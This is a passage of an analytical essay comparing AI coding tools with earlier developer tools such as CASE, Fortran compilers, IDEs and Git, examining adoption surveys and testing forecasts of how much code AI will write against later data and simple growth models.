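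Kemerer thought part of the reason was the time it took to learn the tools. Managers expected productivity to rise from the start, but the first projects with a new tool usually went worse than projects without it. He found one model that put the recovery at about six months and another that put it at more than a year, while some mixtures of products took more than two years. The newsletter CASE Outlook advised buyers to expect half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that.

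On that forecast, a team loses three months' worth of work in the first six months and recovers none of it in the next six. It then gains about a third to half a month's work each month, so it breaks even 18 to 22 months after buying the tool. A manager who reviewed the purchase after a year would have seen only the loss and might reasonably have cancelled it. But Kemerer pointed out that nobody had published data on the learning curve for CASE, so the long-run gain was a guess.

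The results of adopting CASE tools also depended on what else an organisation did. Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer studied more than 100 projects at 22 sites and found that the tools themselves had mixed effects, and that training and structured development methods were among the things that mattered. This suggests that a firm that bought CASE tools to avoid changing how it worked was likely to be disappointed.

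### The assimilation gap

In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) named the difference between buying a technology and using it the "assimilation gap". They measured it by comparing two curves, one for firms that had acquired a technology by a given date and one for firms that had deployed it.

Suppose 100 firms are potential customers for a tool, and one buyer in five puts it to use:

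| Year | Firms that have bought it | Firms that have deployed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | 70 | 14 | 56 |

An analyst who looked at sales in year 3 would correctly forecast that most firms would buy the tool within the next year. If she concluded that most firms would soon be developing software with it, she would be wrong by a factor of about five. Some gap is normal for any technology because firms take time to install what they buy, but it matters if deployment doesn't later catch up with sales.

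Fichman and Kemerer compared the gap between purchase and use for three technologies. The gap was very pronounced for CASE, and more moderate but still significant for fourth-generation languages and relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Fichman and Kemerer proposed two causes. Some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, so firms tend to buy early in the hope of joining a future standard. Some are hard to learn, which delays use after the purchase. When a technology has both features, many firms will tend to buy it before they can make much use of it.

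Deployment figures can also overstate a tool's use, because a firm counts as a user even if only one team uses it. If 100 firms of equal size each bought a CASE tool, then by the proportions that Kemerer cited, 25 would have a single group using it and five would use it widely. If that single group is a tenth of a firm's developers, and "wide use" means 60% of them, then 5.5% of all the developers use the tool. Adoption is then 100% measured by purchase, 30% by deployment and 5.5% by developers. None of these figures measures how much of the developers' work the tool did.

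### Why Fortran succeeded where CASE stalled

Fortran had doubters and missed its deadline, as CASE tools often did. The important difference seems to be how soon users could see the benefits. A 704 user could write one program in Fortran, run it, and compare the time and cost with the old way that same month, so anyone who doubted its efficiency could measure it. The benefits of CASE were supposed to appear over several large projects, by which time the staff, the tool and the business might all have changed.

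Programmers could also adopt Fortran gradually. They could keep a difficult part in machine code and call it from a Fortran program, so a site didn't have to trust the compiler with everything. With an integrated CASE tool, a whole team had to change its methods of analysis and design before the tool delivered much. CASE buyers also faced a confusing choice of products. Around 1990, Dun & Bradstreet's software business spent a year evaluating more than 100 of them and found none robust enough to build its future packages.

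Generated code could also be hard to maintain. A Fortran programmer could normally fix a wrong answer by correcting the Fortran and compiling it again, without looking at the machine instructions. But when a tool generated only part of a system from diagrams, developers had to write the rest by hand. Once they edited the generated code, the diagrams no longer matched it, and generating it again could overwrite their edits. The team then had to maintain both the diagrams and the code, which could easily take more work than writing the code directly.

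This explanation rests on a single clear success, Fortran, which had unusual advantages. IBM made it available to all of the roughly 60 sites with a 704, which had only 66 of the machines between them, and scientific users already wrote their problems as formulas. Backus acknowledged in 1958 that business data processing was harder, partly because the existing languages were too rigid for its procedures. The later generators that lasted also tended to have narrow jobs, such as querying a database or producing the repetitive code that lets two programs exchange messages. Fourth-generation languages did best at reports and queries because those jobs were narrow too.

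Success also changed what people counted as writing code. In 1958 Backus counted the machine instructions that Fortran produced as the output of automatic programming. Today almost everyone would say the programmer wrote the Fortran and the compiler merely translated it. MacDonell's 1993 survey treated COBOL as the old way of working that newer tools had failed to displace, although a COBOL compiler also writes machine instructions. By Backus's measure, programs had already been writing nearly all new code for decades.

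## Comparing AI coding tools with the earlier tools

Version control and IDEs were once optional tools that careful teams chose, and new employees now expect to have both. On one view, AI coding tools will follow the same path. They will take over some chores while the developer stays in charge, and in a few years using one will seem as ordinary as using Git. If so, a forecast that models will write nearly all code would matter less than it sounds, because the developer's job would stay much the same.

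Companies that sell developer tools often describe AI as a routine part of the work. JetBrains' *Understanding AI’s Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) describes AI assistants as "no longer shiny add-ons" and treats them as a standard part of daily work. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes AI-assisted coding as "now a standard part of the job".

Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, sees a bigger break with the past. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI makes every individual almost a manager of agents, "a sea change from just an individual that's writing code". If he is right, the comparison with IDEs fails on the most important point, because programmers using an IDE still wrote the code, and managers don't usually write what their staff produce. Both companies have a commercial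 interest in their view, though. Stack Overflow markets products for companies' AI systems, and JetBrains benefits if AI looks like a feature of an IDE.

### Years to majority use

AI tools have gained users faster than version control or IDEs did. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of respondents to its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents have spread even faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used them at work in April 2026, up from 31% in 2025.

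| Tool | Starting point | Majority use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control of any kind | about 1973 | between 1999 and 2015 | 26–42 |
| Git | 2005 | 2014 or 2015 | 9–10 |
| Visual Studio Code | 2015 | between 2017 and 2022 | 2–7 |
| AI tools of any kind | 2021 | 2023 or 2024 | 2–3 |
| Coding agents | early 2025 | by April 2026 | about 1 |

The table makes AI's spread look a little faster than it was, because it starts counting at a later stage of development. It dates version control from a prototype inside one laboratory, but Copilot from the day outsiders could try a working product. Our World in Data, a site that compiles statistics, similarly sets use at 0% in 2020 because no mainstream AI coding assistant was available until 2021. Redwine and Riddle counted from the time an idea began to circulate, so they would have chosen an earlier start date for AI.

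"AI tools" is also a loose category. Someone who pasted an error message into ChatGPT in 2023 could truthfully say in a survey that she used AI tools, but she had not adopted anything like an IDE. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* reports that in January 2026, 90% of developers regularly used some AI tool at work, and 74% used one made for programming. Even by the stricter definition, more than half of developers were using AI tools within five years, about half the time Git took to reach that share.

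Surveys of developers' AI use in 2025 gave different figures. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found that 90% of developers used AI at work (Sev, 2026, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*), while Stack Overflow's figure was 79%. Stack Overflow asked about AI in the "development process", so a developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails might answer yes to DORA and no to Stack Overflow.

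Stack Overflow's 2026 figures are also not directly comparable with its earlier ones. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the question changed that year to cover AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and the survey stopped asking whether people were developers by profession. The respondents are probably changing too. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents visit less for simple questions now that AI can answer them. The heaviest AI users have the least reason to visit, so the survey may understate adoption. It drew 30,903 responses in 2026, fewer than half the number of people who answered its question about editors in 2022.

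The gap between the two surveys is wider for agents. JetBrains found that 90% of respondents used them weekly in May–July 2026, while Stack Overflow found in April that 59% used them at any frequency. JetBrains counted only people in coding jobs, while Stack Overflow's smaller April survey included students and academic researchers. Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is, since 82% of those who said they used agents in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey listed ChatGPT. But both surveys found that more than half of respondents used agents, and no plausible correction would make the one or two years agents took to reach that level as long as Git's nine.

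Developers are also using AI tools regularly, whereas many firms left their CASE tools unused. In the JetBrains survey, 68% used agents every day. Developers switch products quickly, though. Claude Code went from about 3% of developers in spring 2025 to 39% in mid-2026, while Copilot fell from 29% to 21% over roughly the same year and Cursor from 18% to 12% in six months. As with editors, a developer can adopt or drop an AI tool without colleagues having to do anything, which also helps explain why AI has spread so fast.

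### Counting users and counting output

Every figure in the table counts people. Nobody asked what share of the code an IDE wrote, although IDEs have changed code automatically for decades. If the shop's developer uses her IDE's rename command on a function that appears on 200 lines, the IDE edits all 200 and everyone regards the change as hers. If she asks an agent to do it, a log like Google's will record the new characters as AI-written, although her part in the work is nearly the same.

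Part of the difference between AI and older tools is in how we credit code to the tool or the developer. The tools also differ in how much they decide. A rename command makes one change that its makers defined in advance. An agent that adds a loyalty scheme to a shop's checkout decides hundreds of small things that the developer never mentioned, so it makes sense to ask who wrote that code.

In JetBrains' survey, 90% of respondents used agents at least weekly, but agents wrote only about half of their code, so the number of users isn't a reliable measure of output. The earlier spread of IDEs and version control is therefore a good basis for predicting adoption of AI coding tools, and that prediction has already largely come true, but it can't be used to predict the share of code AI will write.

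### How the earlier tools helped AI spread

AI tools also spread quickly because IDEs and version control were already in place. Copilot arrived as an extension to an editor that developers already used. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) searched for words such as "Copilot" and "Claude" in the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, where users report faults and ask for features. They found 1,171 matching issues from 2021, 3,168 from 2024, 20,278 from 2025 and 14,786 from 2026 up to 9 June. They link the jump to the arrival of chat and agents inside the editor.

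Many of those issues mention AI only in passing. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out the ones that were really about AI, and it kept 25,227 of 43,761. Only 8,697 of the matches date from 2021 to 2024, so even if all of those were really about AI, at least 16,500 of the AI issues date from 2025 or later. The surge is real, but issues are complaints and requests, which can increase because a feature is popular or because it is broken.

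Version control made it possible to let a program edit a codebase safely. If an agent makes bad changes, the developer can discard the whole branch. Git also allows several working copies of one project, called worktrees, so several agents can work at once without overwriting one another's changes. Air, a JetBrains product for running agents, can keep each agent in its own worktree. Sev's summary of the DORA findings recommends frequent commits and reliable rollbacks to limit the damage when AI-written code breaks something.

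The IDE may turn out to have been only a starting point for AI coding tools. JetBrains concluded from its January 2026 survey that a clearly better standalone tool "renders integrated stacks obsolete", with Claude Code as the leading case. This is a striking conclusion for an IDE maker, though the same article promoted Air, JetBrains' own standalone product. Git has no comparable challenger, since agents inside and outside the IDE still deliver their work as commits.

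### Two years of IDE logs

How AI changes the habits of people who already use an IDE is a separate question, and JetBrains had the data to study it. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed about 152 million logged events from 800 devices between October 2022 and October 2024. Half the devices had used JetBrains AI Assistant at least once in every month from April to October 2024. The other half had never used it. For each group, the researchers estimated how much the monthly count of each action rose or fell from one month to the next:

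| Action in the IDE | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no clear trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the IDE | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the IDE from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

At these rates, after two years an average AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, and an average non-user about 1,700 more. AI users also added about 17 deletions for every 100 extra characters, compared with about 10 for non-users, and they switched windows more often. If the count covers only keystrokes, as "typed" suggests, AI was not replacing typing in these years. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changed the rhythm and focus of the work and did not directly substitute for effort, which is close to how one would describe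 the effect of a good IDE.

The evidence is weaker than the number of events suggests. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that AI users were already busier, and that their steeper trends could reflect the kind of person who adopts early. Developers who adopted GitHub Pro and Docker, which don't write code, also became busier. AI users also had to be active in every one of the last seven months, while non-users only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024, with any empty month in between counted as zero. These selection rules would tilt the AI users' trend upwards even if the assistant had no effect.

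Some of the "non-users" surely also used AI, through ChatGPT in a browser or Copilot. This would shrink the measured difference, so the two flaws bias it in opposite directions.

The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI. Of these, 82% thought it had made them more productive, but half saw no change in how often they edited their own code. JetBrains takes the contrast with the logs to mean that developers largely fail to notice how their behaviour has changed. The study can't establish that, because the logs were anonymous and the survey respondents came from a separate panel, so those who saw no change in their editing may have been right.

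All of this predates the spread of agents. Sergeyuk and colleagues expect the pattern to last because they think more generated code means more checking and pruning. They may be right, but a developer who hands over a whole task may hardly type in the editor, and a keystroke log would then record little.

### Price, variation and checking

Git and Eclipse are free, and Turbo Pascal was a one-time purchase of $49.95, so using them more cost nothing extra. A model needs computing power for every request, and vendors pass the cost on through usage charges or quotas. At a hypothetical $2 per agent session, a developer who starts 20 sessions a day would spend $8,800 over 220 working days, and twice that if she delegated twice as much. If sessions cost enough, typing a two-line fix by hand is cheaper. Usage costs never limited version control in this way, and they limit AI tools less whenever models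 get cheaper.

Rumriankit and colleagues found 590 issues about quotas, billing and subscriptions in the Visual Studio Code issue tracker, making this one of the largest AI topics they identified. In a sample they checked by hand, 49% of the AI issues were about bugs and only 2.4% were about hallucination, meaning false or invented output. The low share isn't evidence that models rarely invent things, because a developer whose assistant wrote bad code would have little reason to report it to the editor's maintainers.

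Older tools, such as a rename command, also behave the same way every time. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different code on two runs, and vendors replace the models every few months. For both reasons, a developer can't test a request once and then rely on it. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a 2024 study of one code-generation service in which users later deleted 18% of the code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. One developer they interviewed said of AI's work, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy."

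Stack Overflow's survey results on trust in AI are hard to compare between 2025 and 2026 because the answer options changed. *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year before. In 2026 the company announced that 87% had some level of trust, up from 31%. But the 87% includes the 48% who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and someone who felt that way in 2025 could reasonably have chosen "distrust". Only 6.6% trusted AI for many tasks including important work decisions.

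Developers were similarly cautious about where they used AI, keeping it mostly to work they could judge. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

Time spent checking AI output may be reducing the time AI saves. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers the annual survey by Atlassian, the maker of Jira. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, and only 28% found their work noticeably smoother than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending even more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. The drop is so steep that something besides checking probably contributed. After a year with agents, people may have forgotten what the work was like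 without them and be comparing this month with last month instead.

The effect of AI coding tools also depends on an organisation's existing habits. According to Sev, DORA found that AI increased both the amount of software teams delivered and the instability of delivery. Harvey (2026) argues in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the DORA research, that AI magnifies what an organisation already does well or badly, and urges engineering leaders to move past bottlenecks such as code review. CASE tools similarly depended on training and working methods. Version control depended less on how well a team was run, since even a badly run team could recover an old file.

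### The compiler as the rival comparison

Of the earlier tools, the compiler most resembles what AI companies forecast. Compilers came to produce most machine code, and people soon stopped reading it. If AI follows the same path, developers will write requests in English and have no more reason to read the resulting code than they now have to read machine instructions.

Developers could use Fortran compilers without reading the output because a Fortran program specifies exactly what to calculate, and the compiler chooses only how. An instruction to an AI agent such as "Accept postcodes with spaces" doesn't specify how to handle two spaces, a tab or a missing letter, so the agent decides. A developer who never reads the code may not learn what it decided until a customer complains.

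Compilers also make mistakes very rarely. When a program fails, the programmer suspects her own code first, and she is nearly always right. If an agent's changes are wrong 1% of the time and a team merges 40 of them a week without review, it will ship a faulty change about every two and a half weeks. Each time its site breaks, the team will have good reason to suspect the agent's code, and somebody will have to read it.

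AI coding tools are far from working like compilers. Fortran programmers keep their source code and discard the machine code, because they can reproduce it at any time. Teams that use agents commit the generated code and usually discard the conversation that produced it, since running the same request again would give them a different program. The code is still the master copy, so someone has to be able to understand it. Teams could keep the requests as the master copy instead, but after the first hand edit the requests would no longer match the code, the same problem that CASE users had with their diagrams.

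People who expect AI to follow the same path as the compiler can reply that nobody needs to read code if something else checks it reliably. The strongest candidate is formal verification, in which a developer or a model writes a precise statement of what the program must do and a proof that the code does it. A small, predictable program then checks every step of the proof. Tests try only the inputs that somebody thought of, but a proof can cover every possible input. It also doesn't matter how erratic the model is, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again.

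The developer then reads the specification instead of the code. This is a clear improvement for the postcode fault, because the rule that spaces make no difference to the address fits on one line. Other requirements are much harder to state precisely. A proof checker cannot check a requirement as vague as "customers should find the checkout easy to use". A precise specification can also be wrong. If it mistakenly says that the shop must reject every postcode in Wales, a proof would guarantee that the code does so.

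AI review covers more than the earlier tools do, because a model can comment on vague requirements as well as exact ones. How useful it is depends on whether the reviewer misses the same things as the author. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes contain a fault and an AI reviewer catches 80% of all faults. Then 1% of changes go out faulty. But if half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the reviewer catches none of those and 80% of the rest, then 3% of changes go out faulty, 2.5% with a shared fault and 0.5% with another kind.

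For now, people mostly supervise AI coding tools. Stack Overflow's retrospective describes AI's part in software engineering as predominantly "assisted rather than autonomous", and its April 2026 survey found agents at work mostly under human monitoring. But supervision has already lapsed in places, since fewer than half of the merged agent pull requests that Amplifying checked had a formal review by a second person. Programmers stopped reading machine code after the compiler had proved dependable, but a team that stops reading an agent's code because there is too much of it has no such evidence that the code is dependable. The only way to get some is to have people read a sample of the changes that the automatic reviewer passed.

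## Forecasts of the share, tested against the record

Few published forecasts about AI and programming predict the share of code that AI will write. Most predict something related, such as how many engineers will use the tools or how much the tools will cost. The target dates of several forecasts have now passed. Amodei's forecast was far too high for most companies, while some forecasts of tool adoption or model ability were too low.

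### What the forecasters claimed

Dario Amodei made the best-known forecast in March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Within twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. He expected programmers to keep deciding what to build, how it should fit with other code and whether a design was secure.

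Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a longer-range prediction that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030, according to TechSpot. He qualified it by saying that "authorship is still going to be human".

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, has mostly forecast adoption. Gartner (2023) expected half of enterprise software engineers to use AI coding assistants by 2027. Gartner (2024) forecast 75% by 2028, up from under 10% in early 2023. It came closer to forecasting a share in 2025, when CIO Dive reported that Gartner expected enterprises to create 40% of their new production software with "vibe coding" by 2028. CIO Dive defines vibe coding broadly, as using AI to create working code, but many programmers use the term only for code that nobody reads.

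Forecasting platforms add little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What percentage of developers will agree* (2025) asked how many developers would say that AI will eventually replace them, and drew four forecasters. A private forecaster published a more useful prediction around the start of 2026. *AI-generated code will account for more than 30% of commits* gives a 70% chance that this will be true of GitHub's 50 most-starred projects by the end of 2026.

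| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Gartner | 50% of enterprise engineers use AI assistants | 2027 |
| April 2024 | Gartner | 75% of enterprise engineers use them | 2028 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 |
| 2025 | Scott | AI generates 95% of code | 2030 |
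| 2025 | Gartner | vibe coding creates 40% of new enterprise software | 2028 |
| about January 2026 | private forecaster | over 30% of commits in 50 top projects (70% likely) | 31 December 2026 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI does most or all of the work | July 2026–January 2027 |

Amodei made the last of these forecasts at Davos (Fortune, 2026). It is much bolder than his first because it covers the work of software engineering, not only the code.

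### Amodei's forecast after six and twelve months

If "the code" meant all code, Amodei's forecast was badly wrong at its first deadline. Google announced a share of 50% in autumn 2025. Respondents to Sonar's October survey put the share at 42%, including code that AI had only assisted, and DX's average for the last quarter was 22%. In January, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic but put the share at most other businesses at 20–40%.

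Some of the earlier verdicts rested on weak evidence. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast and received an F, but Claude was summarising surveys, so its grade added no evidence to them. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared the forecast with Google's 25%, a figure several months older than the forecast. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information that he would not be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of front-end code, the code for the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share of back-end code was much lower.

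Redwood Research judged the forecast wrong even on the generous assumption that Amodei meant only Anthropic. It read "three to six months" as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35% chance of failure. The author, who had doubted the forecast, guessed that a full set of sceptical probabilities would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning they would have given a little over twice the probability to what actually happened. The sceptic would therefore have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%.

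Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the forecast. It is unclear from the company's statements whether it did. In January, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the figure in its title, and Boris Cherny put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%". Yet Anthropic's strict count of merged lines, published in June, was "over 80%" for May. That count misses some of Claude's work, so the true share may have been 90%. But if Anthropic had reached 90% on its strictest measure, it would probably have said so.

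Amodei defended the forecast in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he maintained that it "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He also called it a very weak criterion, which people had misread as a forecast about jobs, and made it the first step in a series that gets harder:

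1. models write 90% of the lines of code;
2. models write all of them;
3. models do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos;
4. models do all the tasks that engineers do today;
5. demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He expected engineers to find higher-level work even after the fourth.

His reply is fair about jobs, since in 2025 he had stressed the decisions left to programmers. It is less convincing about scope, because the original forecast was not limited to "some places". With so many teams writing software, some will reach almost any forecast share long before teams in general do.

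The twelve-month forecast is harder to grade because it includes the word "may". Many people missed that word, including Fortune (2025), which wrote in a photo caption that Amodei predicted AI would write all code within a year. When the year ended in March 2026, the share was 68.62% in Google's logs, and DX's respondents reported about half that or less. AI was not yet writing essentially all code, though it was for some individual engineers.

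On the anniversary, Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) was more favorable. It guessed that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all lines written that day, because people were using it to make software that nobody would otherwise have written. The surveys don't support the guess for professional work, and nobody has counted the lines in throwaway programs. But the reasoning matters for any forecast of a share. If developers keep typing 100 lines a day and models write 900 more for programs that would not otherwise exist, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any human-written lines.

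### Forecasts that were too low

Gartner's adoption forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Gartner expected 75% adoption in 2028, but by January 2026, 74% of developers in JetBrains' survey already used an AI tool made for programming. Adoption seems to have reached the forecast level about two years early, although JetBrains did not restrict its survey to large enterprises.

AI experts have also underestimated what models can do. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best model would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five and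 each was worth nearly seven points. Even so, it reached the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

These misses are compatible with Amodei's, because models can improve faster than experts expect while companies adopt them more slowly than the models' makers expect.

Sceptics have published little about the share itself. Forrester's *Predictions 2025* predicted that at least one organisation would try to replace half its developers with AI and fail. That is nearly impossible to disprove, because a firm that failed would be unlikely to publicise it. More usefully, Forrester's 2024 survey found that developers spent about 24% of their time coding. If AI took over all of that and nothing else changed, the same team would finish its work in 76% of the time, raising its output by about 32%. AI could therefore write nearly all code, as some forecast, and still raise output much less than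 that share suggests.

Some of the open forecasts will be easier to grade than others. The private forecaster's comes due at the end of December. Amplifying found an agent's mark on between 18% and 30% of recent public pull requests, but the forecaster's rules also accept commits identified by their style, which could raise the share a great deal. Several of GitHub's most-starred projects are also reading lists or study guides with little code. Gartner's forecast of 40% may already have come true if "vibe coding" means any use of AI to generate code, since DX's respondents reported 52.7% in the second quarter of 2026. If it means generating code that nobody reads, there is no figure to compare with the forecast.

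### Drawing an S-curve through Google's figures

A simple way to forecast a share is to assume that it follows an S-curve: slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. The usual version is the logistic curve. It is easiest to work with in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

Here s is the share and ln is the natural logarithm. At 50%, AI writes one line for each human line, so the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 75%, the odds are 3 and the log-odds are 1.10. At 90%, the odds are 9 and the log-odds are 2.20. On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every month, so they form a straight line that is easy to extend. The share grows more slowly as it nears 100%, and going from 90% to just under 99% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%.

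In Google's logs, AI's share rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. The log-odds rose from −0.896 to 0.782, or 0.153 a month. At that rate, the share would reach 90% around the turn of 2026–27, 95% in about May 2027 and 99% in spring 2028.

The company's announcements give a wider range of dates. They went from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026:

| Figures used | Rise in log-odds per month | Google reaches 90% |
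|---|---|---|
| Logs, April 2025 to March 2026 | 0.153 | around the turn of 2026–27 |
| Announcements, October 2024 to October 2025 | 0.092 | April 2027 |
| Announcements, October 2025 to April 2026 | 0.183 | October 2026 |
| Announcements, whole 18 months | 0.122 | January 2027 |

The announced share seems to have grown twice as fast in the second period as in the first. The spread of agents during 2025 could explain this, but so could an imprecise date. If Google had reached 50% in August and announced it in the autumn, the two rates would be 0.110 and 0.137, and most of the acceleration would disappear. Outsiders can't check the October 2026 date, because Google's April figure was still the one in circulation that month.

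By the same arithmetic, Scott's forecast looks less daring than it did in 2025. If AI wrote about half of all professional code in mid-2026, as the JetBrains and DX surveys suggest, the log-odds would have to rise by 0.05 to 0.07 a month to reach 95% by 2030, depending on whether Scott meant the start or end of that year. That is less than half the rate in Google's logs.

The curve can overestimate adoption when a tool is close to universal, as it did for Git. Among Stack Overflow's respondents, Git's share rose from 69.3% in 2015 to about 87% in 2018. Extending the curve from those figures gives about 97% for 2022, but the survey found 93.9%, so nearly twice as many respondents as forecast were not using Git. The last people to adopt a tool often have particular reasons for avoiding it, and those reasons don't weaken as fast as the tool spreads among everyone else.

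### Why the curve can't predict its own ceiling

The 1 in the formula ln(s / (1 − s)) represents an assumed final share of 100%. As long as the log-odds keep rising, the share must approach 100%, whatever the data. Someone who uses this curve to show that AI will write nearly all code has therefore assumed the conclusion and used the data only to estimate when it will happen.

Suppose that a fifth of Google's new code has to come from people, perhaps because it is too delicate to hand over. The ceiling is then 80%, and the right formula is ln(s / (0.8 − s)). Both of Google's logged figures fit that curve exactly, because two points will fit a logistic curve with any ceiling above the higher one:

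| Assumed ceiling | April 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 68.6% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| 100% | 29.0% | 50.5% | 68.6% | 89.6% |

Halfway through the period, the three curves are within four points of one another, a gap that ordinary monthly variation could hide. By December 2026, the highest and lowest are more than 11 points apart. The data therefore can't show where the ceiling is until the share gets close to it. A slowdown at Google would also be ambiguous at first, because every S-curve slows as it nears its ceiling.

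Ceilings may also differ within the company. The share had already levelled off in some parts of Google by the end of the study, and a company's total can appear to rise smoothly toward 100% while some of its teams have settled well below that.

### How long standing code takes to change

Even a share of new code that rises quickly changes the standing code slowly. Take a codebase that stays the same size while its owners replace a fraction r of it each year, choosing lines regardless of who wrote them. If AI writes 75% of the replacements, the AI-written share S of the whole codebase grows by r × (0.75 − S) a year. The first term counts the AI-written lines that arrive, and the second counts the older AI-written lines that disappear. Starting from zero, the solution is:

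S = 0.75 × (1 − e^(−rt))

where t is the number of years. For S to reach half, e^(−rt) must fall to one third, so rt must equal ln 3, or 1.10. With a tenth of the code replaced each year, that takes 11 years. With a fifth, it takes 5.5 years. However long anyone waits, the share never exceeds 75%, because people go on writing a quarter of the replacements.

Extra code shortens the wait. If the codebase also grows by a fraction g each year and AI writes the same share of the additions, the formula is unchanged except that r + g takes the place of r. A codebase that replaces 10% a year and grows by 20% behaves like one that replaces 30%:

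| Replacement plus growth per year | Years to half, AI writes 75% of new code | Years to half, AI writes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Large rewrites would shorten it too. TechSpot quotes Pichai as saying that agents and engineers together finished a particularly complex code migration at Google six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Work that companies used to put off for decades may become worth doing. If agents rewrote a fifth of an old codebase in one project, and the owners then replaced 10% a year as before, the AI-written share would reach half in about 8 years instead of 11.

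The wait could be longer than the formula suggests because owners don't choose which lines to replace at random. If half of a codebase is an old core that everyone is afraid to change, and owners replace a fifth of the other half each year, the overall replacement rate is still 10%. But AI can then write at most 75% of the half that gets replaced, so its share of the total stops at 37.5% and never reaches half.

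AI-written code may also be less durable. The guide *Gartner® Report*, on the site of the software company Tray.ai, repeats Gartner's forecast that by 2028 organisations will retire 60% of vibe-coded applications for failing to deliver value. If AI writes 75% of new lines, and owners replace a fifth of AI-written lines and a tenth of human-written ones each year, AI's share of the codebase settles at 60%. In a codebase of 100 lines, owners would then replace 12 of the 60 AI-written lines and four of the 40 human-written ones each year, and AI would write 12 of the 16 new lines, keeping its share at 60%.

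### What pushes the share up

Most of the pressure comes from better models, and METR's time horizon is a common measure of their improvement. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them involving software. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

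For example, a model might succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks. Its horizon is eight hours, but a user who wants it to succeed 80% of the time would have to limit it to tasks of at most a little over two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for a working day. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the many posts that use METR's graph to suggest that models will soon replace much of the workforce.

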